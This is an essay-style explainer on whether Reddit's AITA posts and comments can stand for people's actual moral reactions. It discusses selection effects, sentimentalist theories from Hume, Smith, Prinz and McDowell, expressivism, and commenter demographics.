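# Written online moral discourse as a proxy for people's actual moral reactions

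## What online moral text records and why it is used

People publicly judge one another's conduct in online forums, comment threads and social media posts, creating an enormous written record of blame, excuse and approval. Psychologists and computer scientists study this record as evidence about everyday morality, and companies train language models on it. In moral philosophy, sentimentalists hold that moral judgments, or moral facts themselves, depend on emotional responses such as anger, guilt and approval. For them, a record of how millions of people respond to each other's acts would be valuable evidence, as long as the writing reflects those responses. But people write for many reasons, and what they write can differ from what they felt.

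Researchers who want such text often use r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a forum on the discussion site Reddit. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started it in 2013 after a dispute about the office air conditioning. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) reports that he had first submitted his question to a general forum several times, but its moderators kept rejecting it. AITA now draws 2.8 million visitors a week, according to the forum's live counter, cited in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

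A poster describes a conflict they took part in and asks whether they were in the wrong. Strangers answer with a code and usually give reasons. YTA ("you're the asshole") means the poster is at fault, and NTA means the poster is not. ESH ("everyone sucks here") means everyone is at fault, NAH means no one is, and INFO asks for more information. Readers vote comments up or down. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* that after 18 hours a bot tags the post with the judgment of the highest-scoring comment, so the community's official answer comes from one comment and the votes for it.

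### From an event to a corpus

WHYY's public-radio report *What's fueling the rise of AITA* opens with the story of Carson, a teenager in Sydney who had hoped for a car at Christmas. He woke to his sister's screams and found her outside, hugging their parents beside a new Hyundai. The car was her present, and his was a phone case.

He told the reporter that he was crushed and "kind of wanted to punch her", but at the time he said nothing and went to his room. His reaction was strong but left no written trace at that moment, and if he had got over it by lunchtime, it never would have. Even the description of his anger comes from an interview he gave afterwards, and nobody else had access to the feeling itself.

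Carson raged to his friends first and decided to post on the forum only a few days later. Many people with a grievance presumably tell only their friends. He also admitted that he had never really believed he was in the wrong. He wanted to vent and to hear that his parents were to blame, so his post, though phrased as a question, was closer to an appeal for support. The forum's moderators also forbid posts about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, which excludes some of the conduct that people feel most strongly about.

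To post, Carson had to write up the morning as a story under a title beginning with "AITA". The form requires a question about blame, so any hurt or disbelief has to go in the story around it. Posters are supposed to present both sides, but they choose the facts. Carson's parents, who by his account stayed somewhat mystified by his reaction even after he confronted them, did not contribute to the post. Posters can also add things, such as a sharper detail or a guess at someone's motive, and can later edit their text in response to comments. When Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) compiled *Scruples*, a collection of AITA posts and judgments, they retrieved the original text from a bot that preserves it in the thread.

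Within a few hours Carson had almost 700 comments, most of them expressing outrage on his behalf. The commenters were reacting to his account of the car and the phone case, which Carson had reacted to firsthand. The moderators instruct commenters that their main task is "to assign blame and pass judgment", so a reader who mostly felt sorry for the family had no code for that response. Readers who felt indifferent and moved on left no record. Some Reddit comments are not written by people, although Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts AI-generated content at only around 5 percent across the site, compared with perhaps 40 percent on LinkedIn.

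Votes carry less information than comments because an upvote adds one point whether the voter agrees with the verdict, sympathizes with the poster or enjoyed a joke. Yet votes decide which verdict becomes the official one. They are also easy to fake. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), Reddit removes nearly 2 million false votes a day across the site, a figure that doesn't include the false votes it fails to catch.

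Some posts later disappear. Posters delete their stories or abandon their accounts, especially "throwaway" accounts opened for a single post. Moderators remove posts and lock threads, and software has begun to help them. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes an optional tool that uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a forum's rules. Each forum's moderators choose whether the tool flags the post or removes it. Researchers then filter what remains. Nguyen and colleagues kept posts with at least 50 words and ten comments, among other conditions, which left 108,307 of 148,691. Carson's thread would easily have met the ten-comment minimum, but a two-line question with four replies would have been excluded. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) dropped posts shorter than 1,000 characters.

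Researchers who build a dataset often reduce each thread to a single label, which discards the reasons given in hundreds of comments. Labeling can also add meaning. In one *Scruples* entry, a man closes the door on a salesperson before the visitor can speak, and seven commenters judge him NTA ("not the asshole"). Lourie and colleagues convert NTA into a class for "other is wrong", so the entry's label puts the salesperson in the wrong, though some of the seven may have meant only that the man had done nothing bad.

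The other route is pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The model processes very large amounts of text and, at each point, computes the probability of each possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer used more probable. Nobody marks which sentences were sincere, and the codes are just more words to predict. Training therefore favours a model that can continue a thread about a phone case as people on such forums would. Reddit's text is valuable for this purpose. Reagle puts the company's data licensing arrangements around its 2024 stock-market listing at $203 million over two to three years, including $60 million from Google.

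### Reaction, expression and verdict

Carson's story contains several things that people commonly call "moral judgment". A moral reaction is what a person feels in response to an act, such as anger, guilt or approval, whether or not they express it. Carson's fury when he saw the car was a moral reaction. A moral expression is what a person says or writes about whether an act is right or wrong, such as Carson's complaints to friends and his post. A verdict is a moral expression that explicitly assigns blame or no blame, such as a commenter's NTA.

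Any of these can occur without the others. Carson had a reaction in front of his parents but didn't express it. A commenter can type YTA after calmly working out who broke an agreement, while feeling very little. Another can be angry at everyone in the story and still choose NTA because the poster seems the least bad. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction for confidence. They used a language model to sort comments into certain and uncertain by their wording, and they treat the result as expressed confidence, which may differ from the confidence people privately have.

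Researchers who use online moral writing to study people's moral feelings are using a proxy, something measured in place of the thing they want to know. Survey answers are also proxies for attitudes, but researchers choose the survey questions. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, a framework for errors in research with online traces, point out that people leave such traces without any prompt from a researcher. This removes the temptation to please an interviewer, but the researcher has no control over what people are responding to and may misread them.

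Sen and colleagues divide the possible errors into two types. Measurement errors occur when an online trace doesn't reflect what it is meant to measure, as when a researcher mistakes a sarcastic comment for real outrage. Representation errors occur when the people who left traces differ from the people the researcher wants to study, as when Reddit commenters are treated as a sample of all adults. Downloading every comment on Reddit removes neither type of error, because comments can still be misread and people who never use the site are still left out.

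A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some people, cases or reactions are more likely than others to enter the record. In moral text, the selection of reactions deserves particular suspicion. Suppose 1,000 people read a post that angers 100 of them and leaves 900 indifferent. Half of the angry readers and 1 percent of the indifferent ones comment, all sincerely. The thread then has 50 angry comments and 9 indifferent ones, so about 85 percent of the comments are angry although only 10 percent of the readers were. Checking whether the commenters mean what they write would not reveal this distortion.

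### What people say, what they feel and what is right

A reader of Carson's thread might conclude that people say his parents treated him unfairly, that people feel angry at parents who act this way, or that the parents actually did wrong. Writers on the subject easily move from one of these claims to another, but the thread supports some much better than others.

Reading the comments is almost enough to show that people say an act is wrong, provided that "people" means those who commented there. Showing that people feel it is wrong also requires some reason to think that the words track what the writers felt and, if the claim covers anyone else, that silent readers felt much the same. Showing that the act is wrong requires a moral premise, which no amount of text can supply. Some sentimentalists offer a response standard, on which an act is wrong if certain people, in certain conditions,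 would disapprove of it. But that disapproval is a reaction, so a sentimentalist must still establish what people feel before NTA ("not the asshole") comments can count as evidence about whether the act is wrong. A philosopher who rejects sentimentalism can accept that all 700 commenters were sincerely furious and still hold that they were mistaken.

The people who build these collections are often careful not to treat the judgments they record as moral truths. Lourie and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of the judgments people make, rather than prescriptive ethics, which concerns what morality requires. Chen and colleagues write that a distribution of judgments does not by itself establish that one verdict is correct. Xie and Chen of the Australian National University, who study the forum, ask on their project page whether they want to build an AI that makes moral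 judgments and answer, "In short, no." People who use the data later can more easily miss this distinction. One class in *Scruples* is described as "author is wrong", and someone who sees only the label and not the paper could mistake a report of what some commenters wrote for a finding about the author's conduct.

### Why researchers use this text, and what else they could use

Online moral text is available at large scale, but Nguyen and colleagues make a more interesting case for using it. Much experimental work on moral judgment relies on invented dilemmas such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Few people will ever face that choice, while nearly everyone has to deal with things like difficult in-laws at a wedding. Study participants also adapt their judgments to what they think the experimenter believes. And the experimenter has already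 decided what the problem is, although working that out is a good part of the difficulty in real life. On AITA, someone involved frames the problem, and commenters can question the framing. Psychologists in a report by the magazine Nautilus made the related complaint that experiments ask about "raceless, genderless strangers", whereas AITA posts describe specific people, such as a brother who proposed at his sister's graduation dinner.

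Online comments are also useful because they can include reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) treats each comment as a judgment together with a rationale, which a bare rating on a survey scale does not provide. The commenter may have come up with the rationale after making the judgment, but it still gives a reader some idea of which feature of the story the judgment was about.

The benefit of having no experimenter is less clear. Carson was writing for strangers whom he wanted on his side, even though he did not adjust his story for a psychologist.

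Advice columns are an older form of the same kind of text, but they record much less of the public's response. An editor picks the letter, limited space keeps it short, and a single columnist answers, so the column records one professional writer's judgment without the range of opinion among readers. An AITA post averages about 400 words, and its comments can run to tens of thousands of words.

The forum most like AITA is probably "Am I Being Unreasonable?", a board on the British parenting site Mumsnet. In *To feel resentful of how much DP's spend on SIL for Christmas?*, RightwayUP01 (2023) described parents who gave a sister-in-law the same presents as their own child, and got 201 replies. The grievance resembles Carson's, but here the poster names a feeling in the title and asks whether it is reasonable. That is an advantage over AITA for studying moral reactions, because AITA posters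 ask about what they did. On another Reddit forum, r/changemyview, posters state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, so commenters have a reason to choose arguments that might persuade the poster, which may not be the ones that moved the commenters themselves.

Comment threads under news stories and short political posts are further from the forum model. The act in question is usually public, so a researcher can check the facts, which nobody can do for Carson's Christmas. But the writers supply no verdict codes and often no reasons, and they may be judging a party or public figure they made up their minds about years ago. Before counting verdicts, a researcher has to infer from a sentence or two whether the writer is judging anyone, and whom.

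## Stating which reactions the text must stand for

A researcher who wants to treat online text as evidence of moral reactions has to decide whose reactions count, to what, and under what circumstances. Sentimentalists have made these choices in very different ways, and a thread that would be good evidence under one of their theories can be nearly useless under another. Most of the theories are versions of the response standard, and they fit a single schema:

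*Act X is wrong if and only if responders R, in conditions C, would feel D toward X.*

In Carson's case, X is what his parents did at Christmas. The responders, R, might be Carson himself, the regulars on AITA, Australians in general or an imaginary perfect judge. The conditions, C, might be the moment he saw the Hyundai or a quiet evening when all the facts are known. The reaction, D, might be anger, resentment or something calmer. The 700 comments come from one set of responders in one set of conditions. They are relevant to whether the parents did wrong only if a theory gives weight to those people's reactions in those conditions.

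The word "would" also affects what counts as evidence. Sentimentalists appeal to dispositions, that is, to how people would respond if they knew of an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), nobody holds the simpler view that an act is wrong because someone actually disapproves of it, since an undetected murder would then not be wrong. A sincere angry comment is evidence of a disposition to be angry, but the absence of a comment shows little, because a person can have the disposition and never see the post.

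In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) gives a version that concerns value in general. Roughly, he counts a thing as a value when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asks what attitude valuing is, what category of things it applies to, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Answering these four questions fills in D, X, C and R. He also asks about the modal status of the definition, which affects what would follow if our dispositions had been different.

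That last question matters to anyone comparing threads from different years. Suppose AITA users became far more tolerant of broken promises over a decade. If wrongness depends on whatever dispositions people have at the time, the newer threads might show that breaking promises had become less wrong. Some sentimentalists instead tie wrongness to the dispositions people have now, partly to avoid the result that slavery would become right if everyone came to approve of it. On this view, the newer threads would show only that users had become more tolerant.

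### Feelings as people have them

The philosopher Jesse Prinz fills in the schema with very little idealization. He holds that moral facts are built out of emotional dispositions, so that an act is wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval toward it. A sentiment, in his sense, is a lasting disposition to feel several emotions. Someone with a sentiment against stealing tends to get angry at thieves and to feel guilty after stealing. The observer does not have to be impartial, calm or well informed. Almost any act has someone who disapproves of it and someone who approves, so the definition, taken literally, makes almost every act both wrong and right. A researcher could avoid that result by stating each finding relative to a person or group.

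Prinz's theory therefore requires a lot of evidence about each person, but not many people. One angry comment could come from a bad night's sleep. Better evidence would be the same user reacting angrily to similar conduct in unrelated posts, along with some sign that the user feels guilty about doing such things. AITA threads tend to provide only one short reaction from each of several hundred people, nearly always to someone else's conduct.

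Lewis's own answers would make a comment harder to use. He analyses valuing as desiring to desire, and his ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. If a commenter is furious with Carson's parents but wishes he could let such things go, his fury doesn't reveal what he values on this analysis. To approach Lewis's ideal conditions, he would also have to imagine in some detail what it is like to live in that family, and a 400-word post may not prompt him to.

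### Feelings corrected for partiality

David Hume traces moral feeling to sympathy, by which he means the passing of feelings from one person to another. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he addresses the objection that people sympathize more with friends than with strangers, yet approve equally of the same qualities in China and in England. He answers that people could hardly talk to each other if each judged only from their own position, so they settle on "steady and general points of view". From these, they consider how someone's character affects those who deal with that person, and leave out their own interests.

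Hume's responders, then, are more or less ordinary people, as long as they take up the general point of view and know the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* notes that, on his account, we must use reason to establish what a person is really like before we can judge them accurately by feeling. Hume also changes what X stands for, because he thinks an act matters morally only as a sign of lasting character. AITA's codes suit this view in one respect, since "you're the asshole" condemns a person, but a post about one Christmas is slim evidence of anybody's character.

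Hume admits that the correction often fails to change people's feelings. He writes that people learn from experience to correct their sentiments, "or at least" their language when the sentiments are too stubborn. In his example, people may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus as they read about him in a history book. They still don't call the servant more praiseworthy, because they know they would admire Brutus much more if they knew him as closely.

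Suppose a commenter condemns a stranger's cruelty in the same terms she would use for a neighbour's, while feeling much less. Her words overstate her moral reaction, but they may accurately state Hume's corrected judgment. A researcher using the text to measure felt reactions would treat the mismatch as an error, while one measuring corrected judgments might trust the words over the feeling. Even the second researcher depends on a claim about feelings, because Hume justifies the words by how strongly the speaker would feel at close range. The comment amounts to a prediction about the commenter's own feelings, which could be wrong.

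Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste*, an essay mainly about judging art, is much stricter about whose reactions count. He treats testing a work's beauty as an experiment that fails unless the person is calm and attentive. One reading isn't enough, because the first brings a "flutter or hurry of thought". A good judge also needs delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, good sense and freedom from prejudice. Hume thinks few people have all of these, and he takes the joint verdict of those few as the standard.

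If the same holds for morals, the number of commenters on each side does not matter in itself. A researcher would need to know which of them read the post carefully and had no private grudge. Hume regards such questions as matters of fact, so a researcher could in principle investigate them, but the answer is seldom clear from a comment. He also allows that some disagreement comes from blameless differences in temperament or custom, and that in those cases there is no standard. An evenly split thread might reflect such differences, or half the commenters might have read the post too quickly.

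The same essay argues that some of the agreement that prudence is a virtue comes from the meaning of "virtue", which every speaker of the language uses as praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses lies freely, while Fénelon's hero faces extreme danger rather than lie. Researchers therefore learn more from comments on particular cases, which AITA provides, than from general statements such as "honesty matters".

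Adam Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that people examine their own conduct by imagining how a fair and impartial spectator would see it, and he treats this imagined reaction as the decisive one. The spectator imagines himself in the place of those involved. He approves of an act if he can share the motives behind it, and he blames someone if he can share the resentment of the person they hurt. Smith contrasts "the man without", the real public with its praise and blame, with "the man within", who judges what deserves praise or blame. A person can appeal from the public's judgment to the man within, most obviously when the public has its facts wrong. Smith remarks, for instance, that someone who applauds us for motives we never had is applauding another person.

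Forum comments come from what Smith calls "the man without", meaning the actual people who judge us. For Smith, their comments would be evidence about wrongness to the extent that they were informed and impartial enough to stand in for the spectator. In one of his comparisons, a litigant who has bribed all the judges may win unanimously and still have no assurance that he was in the right. Carson, who posted in order to hear that his parents were to blame, was in a similar position because he chose which facts the commenters would see.

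Smith also describes approval without present feeling. In *Of Sympathy*, from the same book, a stranger is grieving for his father. We may be too busy to imagine his loss and so feel nothing, but we approve of his grief because experience has taught us that we would share it if we stopped to think. Smith calls this "conditional sympathy". A commenter who types a calm YTA could be in this state. The comment would then record no feeling, though it could be good evidence of a disposition to feel.

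In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth gave a full definition of an ideal observer, who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine anything, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. On his account, judging an act wrong means believing that any such observer would have a certain kind of reaction to it. Firth leaves open whether that reaction is emotional. No forum user comes close to meeting these conditions, so comments are at most weak evidence of how the observer would react.

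AITA threads may be better evidence about the conditions an ideal observer must meet. Firth arrived at his list by examining the grounds on which people actually dismiss moral verdicts, such as ignorance and bias. AITA users do this in public when they answer INFO (not enough information), or when they tell another commenter that she is really talking about her own sister. A researcher could collect these dismissals to learn which reactions the users themselves regard as disqualified. Firth's definition also requires that any ideal observer would react the same way, so if some would disapprove and others would not, there is no fact of the matter on this theory. The evidence would therefore have to show that people agree after faults like ignorance and bias are corrected, which a majority of votes cast before correction can't show.

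### Feelings that an act merits

David Wiggins and John McDowell developed sensibility theory, which holds that an act is wrong if it merits a certain response, or if a virtuous person would respond to it in that way. Since "merits" and "virtuous" are evaluative words, the theory does not reduce wrongness to psychology, and its defenders don't claim that it does. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, similarly distinguishes dispositional views, which concern the attitudes that things cause, from fitting-attitude views, which concern the attitudes that things merit.

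Counting reactions cannot show whether they are merited. If 95 percent of calm, informed readers were angry with Carson's parents, a sensibility theorist could still ask whether the parents deserved it. What the commenters noticed would be more useful evidence. McDowell describes a virtuous person as someone to whom the right features of a situation stand out, while competing concerns no longer count as reasons. Comments that give reasons show what stood out to their writers, but a researcher needs moral judgment to tell good reasons from bad ones. Wiggins adds that nobody can identify the relevant response without already using the concept of the property it responds to. A program that labels comments "angry" would therefore miss the response he means, unless it could also tell anger at a wrong from annoyance at a badly told story.

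Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that an emotion presents its object as being a certain way, and is unfitting if the object is not that way. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable that one lacks. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, envy may be fitting even though it is petty and will do you no good. The pettiness is a reason not to feel envy, but it is the wrong kind of reason for concluding that the colleague has nothing to envy. Similarly, in a stock example, a demon's threat to hurt you unless you admire it gives you an excellent reason to admire the demon but does not make it admirable.

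Disapproving of an act and judging that disapproval is fitting are therefore different states, and either can occur alone. Carson could be furious while admitting that his fury was misplaced, and a commenter could think Carson's fury was justified without feeling any. Commenters may also give advice that doesn't address whether anger is fitting. Telling Carson that staying angry will only harm his relationship with his sister gives him a reason to calm down without denying that his parents treated him unfairly. The Mumsnet poster who asked whether it was unreasonable to feel resentful about a sister-in-law's presents was asking whether resentment was fitting. Someone who replies "no, you're not being unreasonable" may feel no resentment, so a researcher who counted that reply as resentment would be measuring a judgment about resentment instead of the feeling.

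According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith thought the only precise measure of whether a feeling is fitting is the sympathetic feelings of an impartial and well-informed spectator. If he is right, people's reactions could show what is fitting once they were sufficiently corrected for partiality and ignorance. On McDowell's view, such reactions could show this only if the people who had them were already good moral judges, which collecting more of their reactions cannot establish.

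Gert also describes views that treat feelings as detectors, much as people could use the sensation of heat to identify heat before anyone knew what it was. Someone with such a view would need reactions only to find a sample of wrong acts, and could then study what those acts had in common.

### First reactions and considered ones

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that flashes of feeling cause most moral judgments and that people then reason mainly to defend them. In a well-known example, people condemn harmless incest between siblings but struggle to say why. If Haidt is right, the reasons in an AITA comment may have little to do with what produced the verdict. A reaction caught before the person had time to think may therefore seem like the best evidence, and a typed comment like a degraded version of it.

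Jacobson replies that we have very little evidence that people in such studies lack reasons. Sex between siblings carries a serious risk of emotional damage, and people may respond to a risk before they can put it into words. The philosopher Joshua May adds that irrelevant feelings, such as disgust at a foul smell, have only minor effects on moral judgments, while whether the person being judged acted intentionally matters a good deal. If they are right, a written rationale may be a late but honest attempt to describe what caused the writer's reaction.

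Even if Haidt is right about what causes judgments, none of the theories above makes the first reaction the standard. Prinz's account concerns a lasting disposition, which a single flash of anger can misrepresent. For Hume, Smith and Firth, the reaction that matters is one that has survived correction. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, responds to Prinz's complaint that empathy favours some people over others by defending a role in moral judgment for empathic reactions that people have regulated. First reactions still matter to these philosophers because they are what people correct, and people who start with different feelings may still differ after correcting them. But a researcher who could record every reader's anger at the moment of reading would still need to know what the reader felt after thinking it over.

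There is some reason to treat forum comments as evidence of this later reaction. The commenters don't know Carson's family and gain nothing if one side wins. They can take their time, recheck details and consider replies from people who disagree, and they usually give reasons. In Hume's account, people give up their private viewpoints because they keep meeting contradiction "in society and conversation", and commenters in an AITA thread often contradict one another.

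But the resemblance is incomplete. Commenters hear only one side, and they write for an audience whose approval they may want. They can take their time, but Carson received hundreds of comments within a few hours. Strangers can also be partial. A commenter whose own parents favoured a brother may side with Carson before finishing the post. And Hume's general point of view requires sympathy with the people affected, which a detached stranger may not feel.

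Smith gives an example of how people can use strong words when they feel little. He imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow very strongly, reflects sadly on how precarious life is, and sleeps soundly that night. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake. He isn't lying about his sorrow, but a researcher who read only his remarks would badly overestimate his distress.

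Comments written without feeling may still be connected to feeling through rules. Smith thought people make most moral judgments by applying general rules drawn from their feelings about earlier cases. Shaun Nichols proposes a similar modern theory, in which people treat a rule as moral when it forbids something that would upset them even without the rule. A commenter who writes "you broke a promise, YTA" could be applying such a rule, in which case her comment would be indirect evidence of what upsets her.

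But she might only be reporting a rule that she knows others accept. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael Smith distinguishes recognizing a norm from embracing it. Someone can correctly say that a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person without wanting to reply that way. An AITA regular can likewise learn what the forum condemns and apply the rule accurately without caring about it, and might write the same sentence as a commenter who does care.

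### The expressivist reply

An expressivist might answer that this worry about feelings rests on a misunderstanding of moral language. Expressivists explain the meaning of a moral sentence by the attitude it expresses. "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing, just as "The sun is shining" expresses the belief that the sun is shining. Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it, which would take a sentence like "I believe that the sun is shining". So when a commenter writes that Carson's parents behaved badly, the sentence expresses disapproval by convention, whatever the commenter feels. A collection of condemnations would then be a collection of expressed disapproval, with nothing further to check.

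The expressivist may well be right about the words, but this doesn't help a researcher, as the comparison with the sun shows. A father who wants his children out of the house might tell them that the sun is shining while he watches the rain. His sentence expresses a belief he does not have. Likewise, YTA by convention indicates the attitude a commenter has if he means it. It has the same meaning when he doesn't, so the convention can't establish whether commenters generally mean it.

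Subjectivists about moral language hold that "Stealing is wrong" reports the speaker's disapproval, so an insincere condemnation is a false report. A reader still can't tell from the sentence alone whether the report is false.

A sincere condemnation would not guarantee a feeling either. Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer spoke of a special ethical feeling, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later ones identify moral attitudes by their role in a person's psychology. Simon Blackburn includes attitudes toward other attitudes, so disapproving of pollution involves disliking people who don't share one's aversion to it. For Allan Gibbard, to think that stealing is wrong is to think it makes sense to feel guilty for stealing and to resent others who steal, and to think this is to accept norms that permit those feelings. A person can accept the norms without feeling guilt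 or resentment at the time. Sincere condemnations would then be good evidence of the norms people accept, but much weaker evidence of their moral reactions.

Expressivists also wouldn't use the schema as a test of wrongness, because they explain what people are doing when they call an act wrong and don't hold that disapproval makes it wrong. Blackburn treats "it is true that stealing is wrong" as another way of condemning stealing. An expressivist could count condemnations to find out who condemns what, but would still have to decide whether to condemn those acts too.

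### A broken promise under three theories

Suppose Nina promises her friend Tom that she will help him move house on Saturday. That morning someone offers her a concert ticket, and she texts Tom that she can't come. He has to pay for movers he can barely afford. Nina posts the story on AITA, where 80 of 100 commenters answer YTA. The other 20 answer NTA and write that friends cancel all the time.

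On Prinz's account, a researcher needs to find out what each person is disposed to feel about such promises. The 80 verdicts suggest a disposition to be angry when people break them, but the researcher would also want to know whether the same commenters get angry when a friend lets them down and feel guilty when they do it themselves. These feelings don't need to be corrected for personal history. If one commenter is harsh because a friend once abandoned her on moving day, and she has hated unreliability ever since, her anger is part of her sentiment and counts in full. If interviews confirmed that the 80 are disposed to feel this anger and guilt and that the 20 really don't mind, the act would be wrong relative to the 80 but not relative to the 20, and there would be no further question about who was right.

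Smith would discount the harsh commenter until she had set her own history aside. He would also want the commenters to imagine the Saturday from both sides, and to know whether Tom had told Nina that he couldn't afford movers. Tom's own anger matters as far as an informed and impartial spectator could share it. If Tom resolved never to speak to Nina again, the spectator might resent the broken promise on his behalf but not go along with that decision. The most useful comments for this purpose would come from people who changed their minds after Nina supplied a missing fact, because they show how correction changes a reaction. The original 80 to 20 split could shift in either direction.

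A sensibility theorist would ask whether Nina's conduct merited resentment. Neither number can settle that, so the researcher would have to read the reasons and judge them. If Tom had turned down other help because he was counting on Nina, that is relevant to whether resentment is merited. If he will lose a friend by staying angry, that is a reason for him to get over it, but it doesn't affect whether she wronged him. The remark that friends cancel all the time is harder to classify. It is relevant if it means that Tom should never have taken the promise seriously, but not if it means only that many people are unreliable.

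The theories would differ most clearly if all 100 commenters answered NTA and careful interviews found no disapproval in any of them. On Prinz's account, Nina's act would not be wrong relative to those people. Smith would ask whether they would still be unmoved if they had all the facts and had really imagined Tom's Saturday. McDowell could grant that they were calm, sincere and fully informed, and still maintain that they had failed to see what Nina did to her friend.

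## Finding out who writes and who stays silent

Nina's story drew 100 verdicts, but many more people would have read it and written nothing. To learn anything about them, or about people who have never opened the forum, a researcher has to deal with three selection effects: selection of people (who reads and writes on the forum), selection of cases (which conflicts become posts), and selection of reactions (which responses to a post become comments). Each needs its own check, because a forum whose members matched the adult population perfectly might still discuss only family quarrels, and its members might comment only when something annoyed them.

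### Who uses Reddit and who writes on AITA

About a quarter of American adults use Reddit. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) put the share at 26 percent, up from 18 percent in 2021. The newest figure is 25 percent, from Pew's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), as reported in Bonnett's *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media* (2026). The 2026 survey covered 5,511 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the drop may be sampling error. In the 2025 survey, about four in ten college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15 percent of people with no education beyond high school. Adults under 30, men and Democrats were also more likely to use it than older adults, women and Republicans.

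These figures cover anyone who ever uses the site, including people who only read. According to EMARKETER's *Reddit has outgrown its young stereotype*, adults aged 35 and over made up 62 percent of Reddit's American visitors in March 2026.

The people who write on AITA look quite different from Reddit users in general. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) relied on the gender and age that users often state in their stories, as in "F29". They found 105,376 users who had done so consistently, 69 percent of them women. They then looked at the verdicts these users gave on other people's posts between 2018 and 2022. Women wrote 81 percent of these comments. The median commenter was 26, and nine in ten were 38 or younger, although the study left out anyone under 18. A researcher who used Reddit's general demographics to describe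 AITA's commenters would probably get both their gender and their age wrong.

Hou and colleagues could learn a commenter's gender and age only if that person had also posted a story. Of the roughly 1.94 million users who had commented on AITA, 89 percent had never posted. The researchers found that users who disclosed their details commented only slightly more than other users who both posted and commented. That comparison is weak evidence about whether they were typical in age or moral outlook, and it excludes people who only comment.

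The imbalance matters if different groups give different verdicts. Hou and colleagues estimate that commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to answer NTA when they shared the poster's gender. The difference rose to 5.4 points when the poster's opponent was of the other gender, and disappeared when poster and opponent were of the same gender. If the commenters on a woman's post went from 81 percent women to an even split, the average estimate implies that the share of NTA verdicts would fall by only about one point, leaving aside any general difference in how harshly men and women judge. But commenters may be unusual in ways other than gender, and researchers can't tell from demographic figures whether commenters judge as other people do. To find out, they have to put the same cases to a representative sample.

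### Which conflicts become posts

Hou and colleagues also sorted 36,163 posts by the relationship involved. Family conflicts made up 49 percent, conflicts with romantic partners 28 percent and conflicts with friends 14 percent. Work and school together accounted for under 5 percent, strangers for 4 percent, and only 65 posts concerned society at large. The sample contains only posts that state the writer's gender and age, which people may do more often in stories about partners and relatives. Even so, someone studying reactions to dishonesty at work would find far less material here than someone studying weddings.

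Posters also choose which of their own conflicts to submit, and these may differ a good deal from the conflicts people have in general. Someone like Carson, who is sure he is in the right, may post to hear it confirmed, while someone who knows he behaved badly has little reason to ask. This could explain why about 70 percent of the verdicts in the study cleared the poster of blame, so the figure doesn't show that people are lenient.

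### A few accounts write much of the text

A small share of the people who write online produce much of the content. *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors* (Rinehart, 2024) cites an analysis in which the top 1 percent of Reddit users wrote 40 percent of the comments. Very active users also dominated AITA, so Hou and colleagues dropped every commenter with more than 100 comments. They took that number from AITA's honours system, which awards the title "Supreme Court Just-ass" for 100 top-voted comments.

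Research on rudeness provides more detailed figures. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked people how many Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. They compared the guesses with data from *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2023). Kumar and colleagues had scored comments from January 2020 to June 2021 with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic people would find a text. Over those 18 months, 3.1 percent of active accounts posted at least one comment that scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. These accounts wrote 33.3 percent of all comments, toxic or not, which is about 16 times as many per account as the other accounts wrote. Most of their comments were harmless, since toxic comments made up only 0.8 percent of all comments even on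 a slightly looser definition.

In the first of the three studies by Lee and colleagues, participants guessed that 38 percent of accounts had posted toxic comments and that these accounts wrote 38 percent of all content. The guess about content was nearly right, but participants overestimated the number of accounts by a factor of 12. A researcher who counts comments and reports the result as a share of people makes the same kind of mistake.

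The 3.1 percent depends heavily on the threshold. Lee and colleagues went back to the original data and counted accounts again with looser ones:

| Severe-toxicity threshold | Accounts with at least one such comment | Share of active accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 959,007 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 4,758,998 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 7,044,549 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 9,709,756 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 11,306,010 | 33.1% |

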